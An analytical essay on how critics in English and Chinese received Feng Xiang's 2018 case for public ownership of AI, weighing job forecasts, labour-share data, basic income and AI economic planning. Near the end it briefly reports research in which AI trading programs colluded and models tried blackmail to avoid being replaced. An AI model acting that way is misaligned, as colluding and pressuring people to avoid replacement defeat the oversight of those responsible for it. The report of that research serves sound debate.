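# Reception and criticism of Feng Xiang's case for public ownership of AI

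## What Feng Xiang argued and how readers took it up

In May 2018 Feng Xiang, a Chinese legal scholar, published a short essay in English arguing that artificial intelligence would end capitalism and that the state should take over AI. The essay appeared in The WorldPost, a partnership of The Washington Post and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. Feng called for public ownership of AI, meaning ownership of AI systems or AI companies by the state or by citizens in common. The term covers several different arrangements, and Feng never settled on one, which partly explains why readers disagreed so much about what he wanted.

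Feng, born in 1957 and trained at Harvard, holds a chair in law at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He writes on intellectual property, constitutional law and ethics.

### The essay

The essay originated at a workshop on AI that the Berggruen Institute's China Center held in Beijing on 17 and 18 March 2018, where Feng spoke. More than 40 people from universities, research institutes and finance attended. The Berggruen Institute's write-up of the event, *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics*, covers talks on brain-like machines, nursing robots for the elderly and how people might live alongside intelligent agents, but not Feng's talk. The WorldPost published the essay on 3 May, and the journal *New Perspectives Quarterly* reprinted it the same year in volume 35, issue 3.

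Feng, in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, does not number the steps of the argument. Set out in order, they run like this:

1. **AI will destroy most jobs.** Feng treats mass unemployment as inevitable and gives no figures or dates. A market economy works tolerably, if unequally, as long as industry employs most people. Once robots do the work, industry "only produces joblessness".
2. **Private owners will keep the gains.** The evidence is how technology companies were behaving in 2018: Google and Apple parked profits offshore to avoid tax, and Facebook put profit ahead of responsible citizenship. Feng expects the owners to live on rents from their intellectual property, and calls the result a "dictatorship of AI oligarchs".
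3. **AI can replace market signals.** In a market, prices tell producers what to make. Feng thinks that big data and constant feedback could do this job, so that a planned economy, in which an authority decides what people produce and who gets it, would finally work.
4. **Technology this dangerous is safe only with a strong state.** Feng compares AI with nuclear and biochemical weapons. No individual or private company, he concludes, should possess "any exclusive cutting-edge technology or core AI platforms".
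5. **So the state should nationalise AI, and China can lead the way.**

Mass unemployment and hoarded profits make a case for moving money from the owners to everyone else, but not yet for taking the companies. A government could instead tax the firms and pay out the proceeds. Feng replies only that the companies already dodge tax and that Western law protects property above all else. He uses the claim about planning to defend against the objection that state-run economies have failed before. The comparison with weapons does not depend on these economic arguments. If advanced AI really is like a nuclear warhead, a private company should not hold it even in a country with full employment, so people who think the jobs will survive still have to answer this argument.

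Feng is also much more certain about the problem than about the solution. He writes that AI under market control will "inexorably" produce an oligopoly, and that competition between robots for world markets will "surely" end as badly as the imperialist wars did, but he says only that China's system "could" provide a solution.

### Regulate, supervise or own

Feng asks the state to do different things in different paragraphs. Early on he predicts that joblessness will drive "the idea of socializing or nationalizing AI". Nationalising means transferring a private company or technology to state ownership, while socialising is a looser word that could equally mean cooperatives or a fund in which every citizen holds shares. He later describes a growing need for "regulation of private companies", which leaves them private. He then proposes the ban on private possession of core platforms and warns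 that without nationalisation society could sink back into the misery of early industrialisation. In the last paragraph he asks only for AI to be "properly regulated in this way" and under "social control".

Feng holds up Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, as firms that the state monitors and that do not think themselves above society. Both are privately owned, so he is describing state supervision, in which a government monitors and directs private companies. This is an ordinary feature of what China officially calls its socialist market economy, where markets and private firms operate under Communist Party rule alongside a large state sector. If supervision is enough to keep Alibaba in line, it is hard to see why AI needs nationalising, and if it is not enough, China does not yet have the solution Feng credits it with.

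Feng could reply that supervision and ownership are stages. He calls the spread of regulation "a step closer to a planned market economy", so perhaps supervision comes first and ownership later. But he doesn't say what would trigger the change or which companies it would affect.

Feng is just as brief on what ordinary people would get. He speaks of "universal welfare" and rewrites Marx's slogan about abilities and needs, so that people have a claim on the economy because AI can no longer offer them jobs and a living wage. He never mentions universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. His text is consistent with welfare in the form of cash, free services or a dividend from state-owned robots.

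### Early readers in English

Feng's own editor, Nathan Gardels, was the first to frame the essay, introducing it to readers of The WorldPost in *Artificial intelligence will sharpen the East-West divide*. He wrote that Feng "does not represent any official view" but draws on the "sinicized Marxism" of party ideologists, that is, Marxism adapted to Chinese conditions. Gardels contrasted Feng's position with a new report from the British House of Lords, which proposed a charter of principles to bind private developers: AI should serve the common good, respect privacy and never have autonomous power to hurt or deceive people. On the Chinese side, he compared Feng with Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute's China Center, who wanted the law to treat data in circulation as a public good and the companies that collect it as custodians. Gardels saw hers as a softer position "along the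 same continuum", though it would leave those companies in private ownership.

Gardels quotes Feng at length and accurately, but his selection is lopsided. The passages cover weapons, the end of wage labour, planning and China's leadership, and none mentions mass unemployment or the data billionaires. A reader who stopped at the introduction would have seen Feng as an example of Chinese thinking about AI and missed the economic complaint that opens the essay and motivates most of its argument.

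Other early summaries tend to misstate Feng's argument where it is vague. He leaves unclear who would share the wealth, who would own the machines and how the change would come about, so readers supplied their own answers.

The popular American blog Boing Boing covered the essay on 10 May 2018. Its post, *Chinese law professor*, gives a fair account of the argument about jobs and shareholders, but it mistakes "Xiang" for the surname, which is Feng, and adds that the economy eventually "collapses". Feng instead predicts rule by oligarchs, which can last. The post's larger addition is that Feng thinks Alibaba and Tencent will be open to having their assets shared among "customers, workers, and shareholders". Feng wrote only that the state monitors these firms and that they accept social control, not that they would give up any assets.

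The blog's criticism of the essay is sounder than its summary. It called Feng's idea provocative but "chauvinistic" for assuming that China's system will shed its corruption, its indifference to human rights and its own oligarchs once there is plenty for everyone. Feng does assume this, and gives no reason for it. A commenter on the Boing Boing forum, who found the essay a more or less orthodox Marxist reading of AI, made the useful point that parts of Europe already soften capitalism with taxes that fund a welfare state and rules that protect workers. Feng compares China with laissez-faire and with the technology giants of the United States, but does not discuss Sweden or Germany.

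The left-wing paper Tribuno del Pueblo treated the essay as "good news". Its article *‘Big data’ makes enough-for-all economy possible* reports that Feng thinks "a socialist economy owned by all" could provide a solution. In the original sentence, Feng says that "China's socialist market economy" could provide it, so the article replaces both China and the market with common ownership. It also describes Feng as "speaking to a Los Angeles policy institute". The institute is based there, but the article omits that the workshop took place in Beijing, and most people would assume he spoke in California. These small changes of wording have a large effect, because Feng's model is a country with a ruling party and privately owned internet giants, while Tribuno del Pueblo offers its readers a jointly owned society in which the robots belong to "us". The paper keeps Feng's line that the state must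 step in but drops his comparison with nuclear weapons, the part of the essay hardest to reconcile with ownership by everybody.

The American science-fiction writer David Brin (2018), in *Central Control over AI... and everything else*, treated Feng as a serious opponent and urged readers to read the original essay. But his summary attributes three claims to Feng that the essay does not make. Brin says Feng predicts that each business cycle will widen the wealth gap, but Feng does not mention business cycles. He describes Feng's remedy as "Party-guided proletarian revolution", but in the essay the state steps in as unemployment rises, there is no class uprising, and the only call to unite is addressed to robots. Brin also says Feng fears that an unsupervised AI could threaten humanity's existence. Feng does compare AI with weapons, but the comparison is about who holds the technology, and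 he does not discuss it escaping its holders.

Brin misread the text on that last point, but he came close to Feng's own view. In a talk in Shanghai a year later, *人工智能让我们害怕什么？* ("What about AI makes us afraid?"), Feng (2019) said that machines that became conscious would go their own way, beyond human control. Brin's objections to a single party holding so much power do not depend on his misreadings, because Feng does want a strong state in charge.

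The Serbian-language site of CIRSD, a think tank, recommended *AI will spell the end of capitalism* but listed The Washington Post as the author, which makes a Chinese professor's opinion look like an American newspaper's. Four years after the essay appeared, Quillette published a rebuttal, *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (2022).

### Feng's book and the Chinese discussion

In 2018 Feng also published *Ego Alpha*, a book in Chinese on law and AI. The title comes from the Book of Revelation ("I am the Alpha and the Omega"). Prabhat Katyayan Mishra, a doctoral candidate at Jawaharlal Nehru University who reviewed the book for the Harvard-Yenching Institute, describes it as poetic and fragmentary, with no single central argument. Much of it concerns intellectual property rights. Feng thinks China's adoption of global rules on these rights conflicts with its socialist commitments. He likens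 the rights to a peacock's tail, good for little besides prestige, and wants the law to favour open innovation and access.

This expands on a claim the essay makes only briefly, that AI's owners will collect rents because "the intellectual property they own" governs the means of production. For Feng, the law partly creates the oligarchs' power. That suggests weakening their exclusive rights so that others can use the technology, a remedy short of nationalisation. The essay's wording supports this reading, since the ban it proposes is on "exclusive" technology. But Feng does not himself distinguish between opening access and nationalising, and his comparison with weapons points the other way, because access to weapons like warheads is something people want restricted.

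Mishra calls the book bold and thought-provoking, and objects only to the political programme of its last chapter. In his summary, AI does the labour, people turn to intellectual and creative pursuits, the state owns and guides the systems, and everyone shares the abundance fairly. He writes that Feng shows "a naive sanguinity" in this, but gives little argument for the verdict. The criticism applies to the essay as much as the book, because the sentence of Feng's that Mishra quotes just before it is from the English text, in the *New Perspectives Quarterly* reprint.

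Published Chinese replies that name Feng (冯象 in Chinese) are scarce. The nearest thing to one is a question from the floor at the Shanghai lecture, which the newspaper Wenhui Bao printed in April 2019. A graduate student in communication asked whether Feng's view that AI leads to communism was a new path within Marxism or only added detail to the existing account of how one form of society replaces another. Feng answered that the technology was a chance to re-examine Marxism and test accepted classical theories, in the spirit of Mao's essay *On Practice*. By speaking of a test, he left open the possibility that the theories could fail, a caution he had not shown in his own essay the year before.

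Two Chinese academics reached conclusions close to Feng's, but neither cites him, so their work is not a response to his.

Kou Zonglai is an economist at Fudan University in Shanghai. Kou (2018), in *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI has arrived; can communism be far behind?"), invites readers to take it as economics or science fiction. The economics is more careful than Feng's. In the standard account, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. Better tools raise that amount, so wages grow along with capital, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, stays roughly constant. Kou argues that AI breaks this link because a robot does a worker's job but its earnings go to the owners of capital. More capital then adds robots that compete with workers instead of tools that make workers more productive. No firm will pay a person more than the cost of a machine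 that does the same job, so wages stop rising while output keeps growing, and the labour share falls.

Kou sees a few ways people could keep working. Gifted people can do what AI cannot. Others can work in markets too small to repay the fixed cost of building a robot, such as massage or personal training, though they will not earn much there. Or work could become something people want for its own sake, as Marx imagined under communism, in which case they might accept less than a machine costs. But Kou expects AI in large-scale production to end up cheaper than a subsistence wage, so people would need another source of income. Kou therefore concludes that the only way to keep society in balance is for the whole people to own AI and share its gains.

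That gives Feng's first two premises the mechanism they lack in the essay. It does not support the third, because Kou thinks a fully planned economy cannot work even with AI. He was writing during a Chinese debate on the subject, which the Alibaba founder Jack Ma had helped to fuel in 2016 by predicting a larger role for planning. The economist Xu Chenggang argued in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* (2018) that a new kind of planned economy was impossible. Kou's position shows that one can want public ownership of AI without believing in planning. His phrase for it, "ownership by the whole people", has a narrower meaning than the English suggests, because China's constitution uses the same words to define the state-owned economy.

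The other academic, Liu Haijun, teaches at the School of Marxism of Tianjin Normal University and published *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The civilising role of AI and the paradoxes of its development") in the journal *Marxism Studies* in 2021. Drawing on Marx's *Capital* and its drafts, Liu argues that AI saves labour but puts people out of work, creates wealth but widens inequality, and extends human mastery of nature while people fear it will master them. He traces all three paradoxes to capitalist private ownership and holds that only socialist public ownership can resolve them. He argues that losing a job is a problem only because it means losing income, which happens because workers under capitalism can earn a living only while someone can profit from employing them.

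Liu adds a historical argument that Feng does not make. He argues that private ownership rests on the scarcity of human bodies under slavery, land under feudalism, and machinery under capitalism. Automated production ends the scarcity of goods, and scientific knowledge was never naturally scarce, because any number of people can use it at once, but patents make it artificially scarce. Liu's position here is very close to that of *Ego Alpha*, probably because Liu and Feng both start from Marx. In Shanghai, Feng quoted the same passage of *Capital* that Liu quotes, on the crimes capital will commit for a profit of 300 per cent.

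Feng wants a strong state, while Liu favours managing collective property without a central authority. Liu's picture of collective ownership comes partly from the British writer Calum Chace, whose book *The Economic Singularity* raises the worry that common ownership would concentrate too much power. Liu endorses Chace's suggestion of managing collective property with blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. He also dismisses the fear that machines will rebel, arguing that a machine has no interests of its own and threatens people only when other people use it to. He criticises capitalist ownership throughout but does not discuss China's own private AI companies, which Feng at least mentions.

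## Job losses, concentrated wealth and the choice between basic income and ownership

Feng predicts that AI will put most people out of work and that a small group of owners will take the gains. He treats these as a single event, but a small group can take the gains even if most people keep their jobs.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 a year, everyone has a job, workers receive 60 in pay, and owners receive 40 in profit. Then AI makes workers easier to replace. Nobody loses their job, but nobody can bargain for a rise either, and after some years the labour share has fallen from 60 per cent to 50. If output grew to 120 over those years, workers would still receive 60, and owners would have taken the entire gain.

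Feng's case does not depend entirely on his forecast about jobs. If most people keep their jobs, his complaint about oligarchs still stands. But he expects mass unemployment, "more than anything else", to push countries towards nationalising AI, and without it the political pressure to act against the oligarchs may never build up.

### Sixty years of failed forecasts

Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, and Sean Welsh, who writes on robot ethics, challenged the jobs forecast in their 2022 reply to Feng in Quillette. They wrote that Marxists have predicted the end of capitalism since 1848 and that the German magazine Der Spiegel has run covers about robots and mass unemployment since 1964, but neither prediction has come true.

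This record shows that mass unemployment doesn't follow simply from machines being able to do people's work, since the same reasoning wrongly predicted it for earlier machines. Such predictions leave out how demand responds to lower prices, which Larry Liu (2025) explains in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* using research by James Bessen. When machines make clothes cheaper, people buy more of them and factories hire more workers. Jobs disappear only later, when people have enough clothes and sales stop growing. Feng doesn't try to explain why AI would not increase demand in the same way, which his forecast requires.

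But the record can't show that the pattern will hold for AI. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved to tasks the machines couldn't do, and AI may learn the new tasks too. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, published in The New World, the British journalist Paul Mason summarises an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. They argue that if there is a limit to how complex a task people can manage, but no such limit for AI, output will keep growing while wages collapse.

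Feng's forecast is also odd for a Marxist. As Larry Liu points out, David Ricardo, a defender of capitalism, saw technological unemployment (joblessness caused by machines replacing paid workers) as a serious threat. Ricardo saw that owners could keep the savings from machinery without hiring anyone else. Marx thought that mass unemployment of this kind was unlikely under capitalism, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and drive wages down, and employers have less reason to buy robots when labour is cheap. Marx's reasoning leads to a great many people in bad jobs, which is closer to the 50–50 economy than to a world without work.

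### Jobs by the end of 2026

More than eight years after Feng's essay, official figures show no mass unemployment in either of the countries he compares. Michael Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the American rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026. China's urban rate was 5.1 per cent in October, and Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) puts the average for the first ten months at 5.2 per cent, the same as a year earlier. The Chinese survey covers only urban areas, so it can miss migrants who return to their villages when work runs out.

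The American unemployment rate also leaves out people who are not looking for work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and Rainey attributes the fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. AI could produce this pattern if it discouraged people from looking for jobs, but low immigration is another possible explanation. Dean Baker, an economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), notes that net immigration is close to zero, so the country needs far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the labour force is shrinking at all. The share of people of prime working age who have a job is a better test, because it does not improve when people stop looking for work, and it held at 80.7 per cent.

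Productivity figures also suggest that machines are not replacing workers on a large scale. If they were, the remaining workers' output per hour should jump, but it rose by only 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

National averages can hide losses in particular occupations. The American labour force grew by 4 million between the end of 2022 and September 2024, but Larry Liu cites evidence that generative AI has displaced online freelancers and lowered their incomes. He also cites a 45 per cent fall in advertisements for software development jobs on the site Indeed between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and the end of 2023. The freelance evidence is more telling, because the drop in advertisements had at least two causes besides AI. Interest rates rose steeply over the same months, and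 technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic.

Yang Tianyu, in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, a Marxist analysis from China, argues that AI is built to substitute for labour, but admits that there is no obvious evidence of a substantial fall in the total number of jobs. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, similarly said in November 2026 that he saw "relatively little displacement" so far, but signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

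The amount of work AI can do has grown quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are not whole jobs, and the index leaves out nursing, building and other physical work. Still, a rise like that in thirteen months is a better reason to take Feng's forecast seriously than anything in his essay, and it makes the magazine covers of 1964 a poor guide. Employers may not have caught up yet.

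### Where the money is going

The prediction about owners has been more accurate. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), this is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low on a separate official measure, which covers businesses outside farming. That measure was 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Rebecca Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

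AI can have caused at most a few points of that eleven-point fall. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Matt Phillips, 2026) shows that the business measure had been mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, and generative AI reached the public only in late 2022. Sociologists had already blamed widening pay gaps on weaker unions, weaker labour parties and the growth of finance, trends that were under way long before chatbots.

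Workers' pay can rise even when their share falls, as in the example of the economy that grew to 120. But on Rainey's figures, American hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year to November, slightly less than prices, which rose by about 3.7 per cent. Corporate profits grew by 9 per cent in the second quarter alone.

Investors expect the owners of AI companies to do well. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Bennett and Welsh had argued that Feng exaggerates how much power these owners have, since most of them depend on advertising revenue and have to compete for it. That was a reasonable description of Google and Facebook in 2022, but Anthropic sells AI itself. However, a high share price reflects how much profit people expect, without showing who will receive it, and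 pension funds and small savers can buy shares in a listed company.

Barr thinks the outcome depends on competition. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become a cheap commodity like the internet, benefiting small businesses as well as large ones. If a few firms win, their owners take the gains and labour's share of income keeps falling. According to IANS's *US* (2026), he thinks competition has kept access fairly broad so far. On this evidence, the oligopoly Feng thought inevitable is possible but not certain.

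### Taxing profits or owning them

A government that wants to share out the profits can tax them to fund a universal basic income. It can give all citizens shares in productive companies, with dividends and perhaps votes. Or it can own the companies itself, as Feng proposes.

Go back to the economy with profits of 50. A 20 per cent tax on profits raises 10. A 20 per cent public stake in the companies also yields 10, as long as they pay out all their profit, and each citizen could get the same cheque either way. The two come apart when companies behave differently:

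| | 20 per cent profit tax | 20 per cent public stake |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay out all profit | 10 | 10 |
| Companies reinvest half | 10 | 5 now, and a fifth of whatever the investment earns later |
| Companies hide half from the tax office but pay it all to shareholders | 5 | 10 |
| Votes in the companies | None | Up to 20 per cent |

The third row gives the best argument for ownership that Feng could have made, given his complaint that Google and Apple keep profits offshore. An owner of the parent company has a claim on its profits wherever it books them. But this helps only countries that can get a stake in the parent, and most countries cannot nationalise an American company.

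Feng also does not discuss the price of the shares. Suppose the companies make 50 a year in profit and sell for twenty times that, or 1,000. A fifth of them would cost 200. If the government borrowed that at 5 per cent interest, it would pay 10 a year and receive 10 a year in profit, so the public would gain only voting rights unless profits grew. The government could avoid this expense by using a tax instead or by taking the shares without paying, but seizing shares would make investors worry about what it might take next.

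Brin accepts that technological unemployment is coming and agrees with Feng that it will require some redistribution of ownership. He wants to give all citizens shares in the means of production, which he calls much better than "universal welfare income". He cites the precedent of America's founders, who he says redistributed a quarter of the land in the former colonies. His case against welfare payments is thin, consisting of two works of fiction, Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and Philip José Farmer's *Riders of the Purple Wage*. It also undercuts his own proposal, since a dividend should make people as aimless as a government cheque of the same size would.

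Brin opposes Feng because he thinks power should be spread as widely as possible, and that is also the stronger reason to prefer shares. A new government can cut a benefit in its first budget, but taking away people's property is harder. Shares can also give citizens a say in what the companies do. If people may sell their shares, though, the poorest will sell first and ownership will gradually return to the rich. If sales are banned, somebody has to manage tens of millions of small holdings, which will give that manager a lot of power.

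Bennett and Welsh would leave ownership unchanged. They argue that laissez-faire capitalism is already extinct, and that regulation, competition law and the welfare state can deal with AI oligarchs. They point out that Britain spends half its budget, or a sixth of its national output, on health, education and welfare. But welfare states raise much of their money by taxing wages. As the labour share falls, governments that want to maintain services will have to tax profits more heavily, and Feng doubts that they can.

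### Basic income in China

Yang argues that China's large state companies and official commitment to shared wealth make it the easiest place to pay everyone a dividend from automation. In capitalist countries, he says, a basic income defeats itself. It needs higher taxes, which cut profits, so companies replace more workers with AI, and the newly unemployed then need the basic income too. He argues that China can escape this spiral because its state companies belong to the whole people. Yang writes that a basic income would be "social welfare" in the West but "capital returns" in China.

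The spiral is doubtful. If replacing a worker adds to a company's profit, it still does so after the government takes a fifth or a third of that profit. A tax on wages is more likely to have the effect Yang fears. His distinction between welfare and returns has some merit, since state companies earn money that a government doesn't have to raise from taxpayers. Yang also cites Thomas Piketty's finding that China's large public holdings have slowed the growth of inequality. But the scheme depends on state companies earning the profits from AI, and Alibaba and Tencent, the firms Feng gives as examples, are private. Unless the state takes shares in them, it will have to tax them as a Western government would.

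Yang also believes the Party could order every company to shorten the working week if AI caused unemployment. The Party may have that power, but it has not used it to much effect so far. The average working week at Chinese companies was 48.3 hours in October 2026, according to official figures on the Chinese news site ifeng.

Zhou Xin is more realistic about the politics in *As AI replaces workers, China could consider universal basic income*. Chinese officials have rejected proposals to hand out cash even when many families needed it, partly from fear of making people lazy, and no official policy document mentions universal basic income. Zhou hopes to win officials over by presenting a basic income as a stepping stone towards communism. The sums are less encouraging than Zhou suggests. Government revenue is 22 trillion yuan, or about 16,000 yuan per person, and Zhou proposes that half of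 it could go on a basic income. Each person would get 8,000 yuan a year, or roughly $90 a month, and the government would have half its present budget left for everything else.

### Luxury communism and the end of value

Feng's hope that robots will free people from wage labour resembles fully automated luxury communism, a proposal associated with the British writer Aaron Bastani, in which people hold automation's output in common and live well with little work. But Feng wants a strong state to own AI and guard it as it would a weapon, whereas luxury communism appeals through its promise of leisure and plenty. A critical essay, *A Brave New World in the Making*, argues that luxury communism would itself turn into central rule. According to the essay, people become active citizens partly through working together, and a society that treats work as mere drudgery will leave them with private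 luxuries and no democratic public life.

Mason would separate income from work and weaken the property rights of those who own information, so that software and designs become public goods once their creators have been rewarded. He distinguishes this from state ownership, including China's. His proposal resembles Feng's book *Ego Alpha*, which favours open access to inventions, more than it does Feng's essay. But Mason does not mention Feng, and neither do Yang, Zhou or Yanis Varoufakis, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

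Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, reported in 2026 on a small group of Chinese economists who still take Marx seriously. He writes in *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that AI has given them new confidence. They reason from the labour theory of value, the idea that only human labour creates economic value.

Suppose a chair takes ten hours of labour, four to produce the timber and tools and six for the carpenter's work. On this theory, the chair is worth ten hours. If the carpenter's pay buys goods that took four hours to make, the employer keeps the other two hours as surplus, which is the source of profit. If a robot replaces the carpenter, it passes on to each chair a little of the labour that went into building it but adds no new value, so the employer has no surplus to keep. The first company to automate still profits because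 it can sell at the price its rivals need to charge. Once they all have robots, the price falls and that profit disappears.

Varoufakis's economists think that capitalism can recover from this only through crises or wars that make labour cheap or scarce again. They argue that China can keep automating because its state can put long-term aims ahead of profit. When almost nothing takes labour to make, goods will still be useful but will cost almost nothing, and people can take what they need.

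Most economists reject the labour theory of value because prices also depend on scarcity. A chair made by robots still needs wood, electricity and chips. The theory is also hard to reconcile with Feng's expectation that robots will make their owners enormously rich, and with American profits, which are rising as the labour share falls. Varoufakis attributes such gains to rent, arguing that American technology companies hire out AI agents and take value that workers create elsewhere. Feng makes a similar argument about rents from intellectual property. But if rent is the problem, the remedy is to break the monopoly, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on any theory of value.

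The Chinese argument is most persuasive on price. Varoufakis says that Chinese firms release their industrial AI openly, so that the smallest manufacturer can use it "for a pittance". Barr hopes competition will have nearly the same effect in the United States, and neither approach requires the state to own the AI.

Varoufakis is not convinced. He ends by asking whether the Chinese state would use the robots to let people flourish and then itself wither away, as Marxist theory says it should, or produce "a parasitic elite" that uses AI to enrich itself. He has reason to ask, because in early 2025 some of these same economists told him that China's trade surplus came from a class war against workers in China and the West that benefited only capitalists on both sides. The Chinese state was in charge throughout. If the state owned every AI company in the worked example, it would collect the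 whole profit of 50, and citizens would receive whatever it chose to give them. Feng says the wealth would be shared fairly, but he names no rule that would oblige the state to share it.

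## Whether AI can plan an economy without market prices

Kou wants public ownership of AI without a planned economy. Feng wants both, because he thinks AI's capacity to process information offers "a real alternative to the market signals". He doesn't describe the alternative. In one paragraph he hopes for a planned economy that works, and in another for a "planned market economy". A ministry in a planned economy might decide how much steel each factory gets, while factories in a planned market economy might keep buying steel at a price the state adjusts, which would require AI to do much less.

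### What prices do

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu borrows an example about tin from Friedrich Hayek. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises. A company that makes cans switches to another metal, because tin is a large part of its costs. A company that puts a speck of tin in each circuit board pays the higher price. The remaining tin goes where it is hardest to replace, and neither company needs to know about the flood.

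Ludwig von Mises argued in the 1920s that socialist planners could not make choices like this for machines and factories. If the state owns them all, nobody trades them, so they have no real prices and planners cannot compare the cost of one project with another. Legal scholar Edward Parson's *Max* (2020), a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy, recounts the debate that followed. The socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. Hayek answered in 1945 that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people and nobody can gather them in one place, which economists now call the knowledge problem. Many of these facts are tiny and short-lived, such as a baker's decision to sell yesterday's muffins at half price.

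Lange's final statement on the question, in 1967, was that a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second" (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist). Feng's 2019 remark that planning had merely come too early belongs to the same tradition. Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed planning to be impossible in principle. Feng's view could therefore still be right, but a faster computer helps with only some of a planner's problems.

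### Two factories and a planner

A planner has to compute the plan, gather the knowledge it requires, get truthful reports from the people who have that knowledge, and choose the plan's goals.

More computing power helps with calculating a plan and with gathering much of the information it requires. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales data. Know-how that people cannot put into words is harder to collect, though AI can learn some of it by studying how skilled people work.

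Getting truthful reports is a different kind of problem. Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel for a tractor factory that needs 60 tonnes and a refrigerator factory that needs 40. That is exactly enough, but both managers will be in trouble if they miss their targets, so both ask for more than they need. The planner then divides the steel in proportion to their requests.

| Tonnes of steel | Tractor factory | Refrigerator factory |
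|---|---|---|
| Needs | 60 | 40 |
| Asks for | 90 | 50 |
| Receives | 64 | 36 |

The tractor factory has 4 tonnes lying idle and the refrigerator factory is 4 tonnes short. The arithmetic is correct, so a computer a million times faster would produce the same shortage. If the refrigerator factory had honestly asked for the 40 tonnes it needed, it would have received only 31, so its manager will ask for more next year.

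Now suppose steel costs 10 a tonne and the managers keep some of their factory's profit. The tractor factory would have to pay 300 for the extra 30 tonnes it asked for, so it orders 60. Nobody has to check whether the manager is telling the truth. This works only if the factory bears the cost, because factories will pad their orders at any price if the state covers their losses.

AI could help the planner catch the padding by using sensors to detect idle steel, and the planner could then fine the manager. Parson expects sensors, company accounts and penalties for lying to keep the problem manageable, though he admits that others may dispute this. But a manager can also hide waste by using 64 tonnes of steel where 60 would do. To detect that, the planner has to know how well the factory could have been run, which the manager has an incentive to conceal.

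Parson gives his imaginary AI, Max, unlimited free computing power and still rejects the version of planning in which Max assigns quantities to firms. He argues that managers with some discretion and private information will use both for their own benefit, by skimming supplies, cutting quality or mistreating workers. Replacing them with AI managers might not solve the problem, since a firm's AI might put the firm's interests first.

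The last job is choosing goals. Suppose both factories report honestly but only 80 tonnes of steel arrive. Whether the country should go without tractors or refrigerators depends on what people value, which computing power cannot settle. A market decides by what buyers will pay, which gives rich people more say, while a planner has to decide openly. Parson suggests that voters or a legislature could set a few broad parameters, such as how much weight to give to the worst-off and to the future. Feng asks only that the sharing be fair, and Bennett and Welsh object in Quillette that fairness is notoriously hard to define for an AI because people want different things.

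### The replies that name Feng

Three of the replies on planning address Feng by name: Bennett and Welsh's, Brin's, and *AI and Political Economy*, a blog post by Gregory Robson of the University of Notre Dame and Justin Tosi of Georgetown University. Robson and Tosi quote Feng's sentence about market signals and answer that no AI will ever have the information it needs. They argue that because people's desires and beliefs change all the time, a planner would have to follow the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world economy as they occur. It would also have to model every other AI, including how each of those models the rest. They reject the idea that a planner needs to know only basic facts about human nature, such as the need for water, because nobody can say what water is worth without knowing what people would give up to get it.

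Markets don't meet this standard either. A grocer who sees that the milk ran out on Tuesday orders more without modelling her customers' minds. A planner could do the same as long as people still chose what to buy, and Parson leaves consumers free to choose partly because Max needs the information. The planner would then only have to make fewer mistakes than grocers do. Companies whose rivals use AI also face the problem of AIs modelling other AIs, and they manage with rough guesses. Robson and Tosi's argument is much stronger against a planner that tries to predict what people want without letting them shop.

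They also argue that an AI planner might serve its own interests. They cite research in which AI trading programs colluded in simulated stock markets, and tests in which models tried to blackmail people 80 to 90 per cent of the time to avoid being replaced. This is a fair worry about any powerful AI, including those that private companies rely on, and the trading programs were colluding in a market. However, customers can leave a cheating company if it has an honest competitor, and a single planner would have no competitors.

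Bennett and Welsh make a better argument, which would hold even for a perfectly honest AI. They take it from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. A system can exploit what it knows, by choosing whatever has worked best so far, or explore, by trying something else in case it works better. Exploring suits a world that is poorly understood, as an economy is, so they conclude that even the most intelligent planner possible should divide itself into many copies, let each specialise in local conditions, and learn from the best results. They think markets already do this, because customers abandon bad products and other firms copy good ones.

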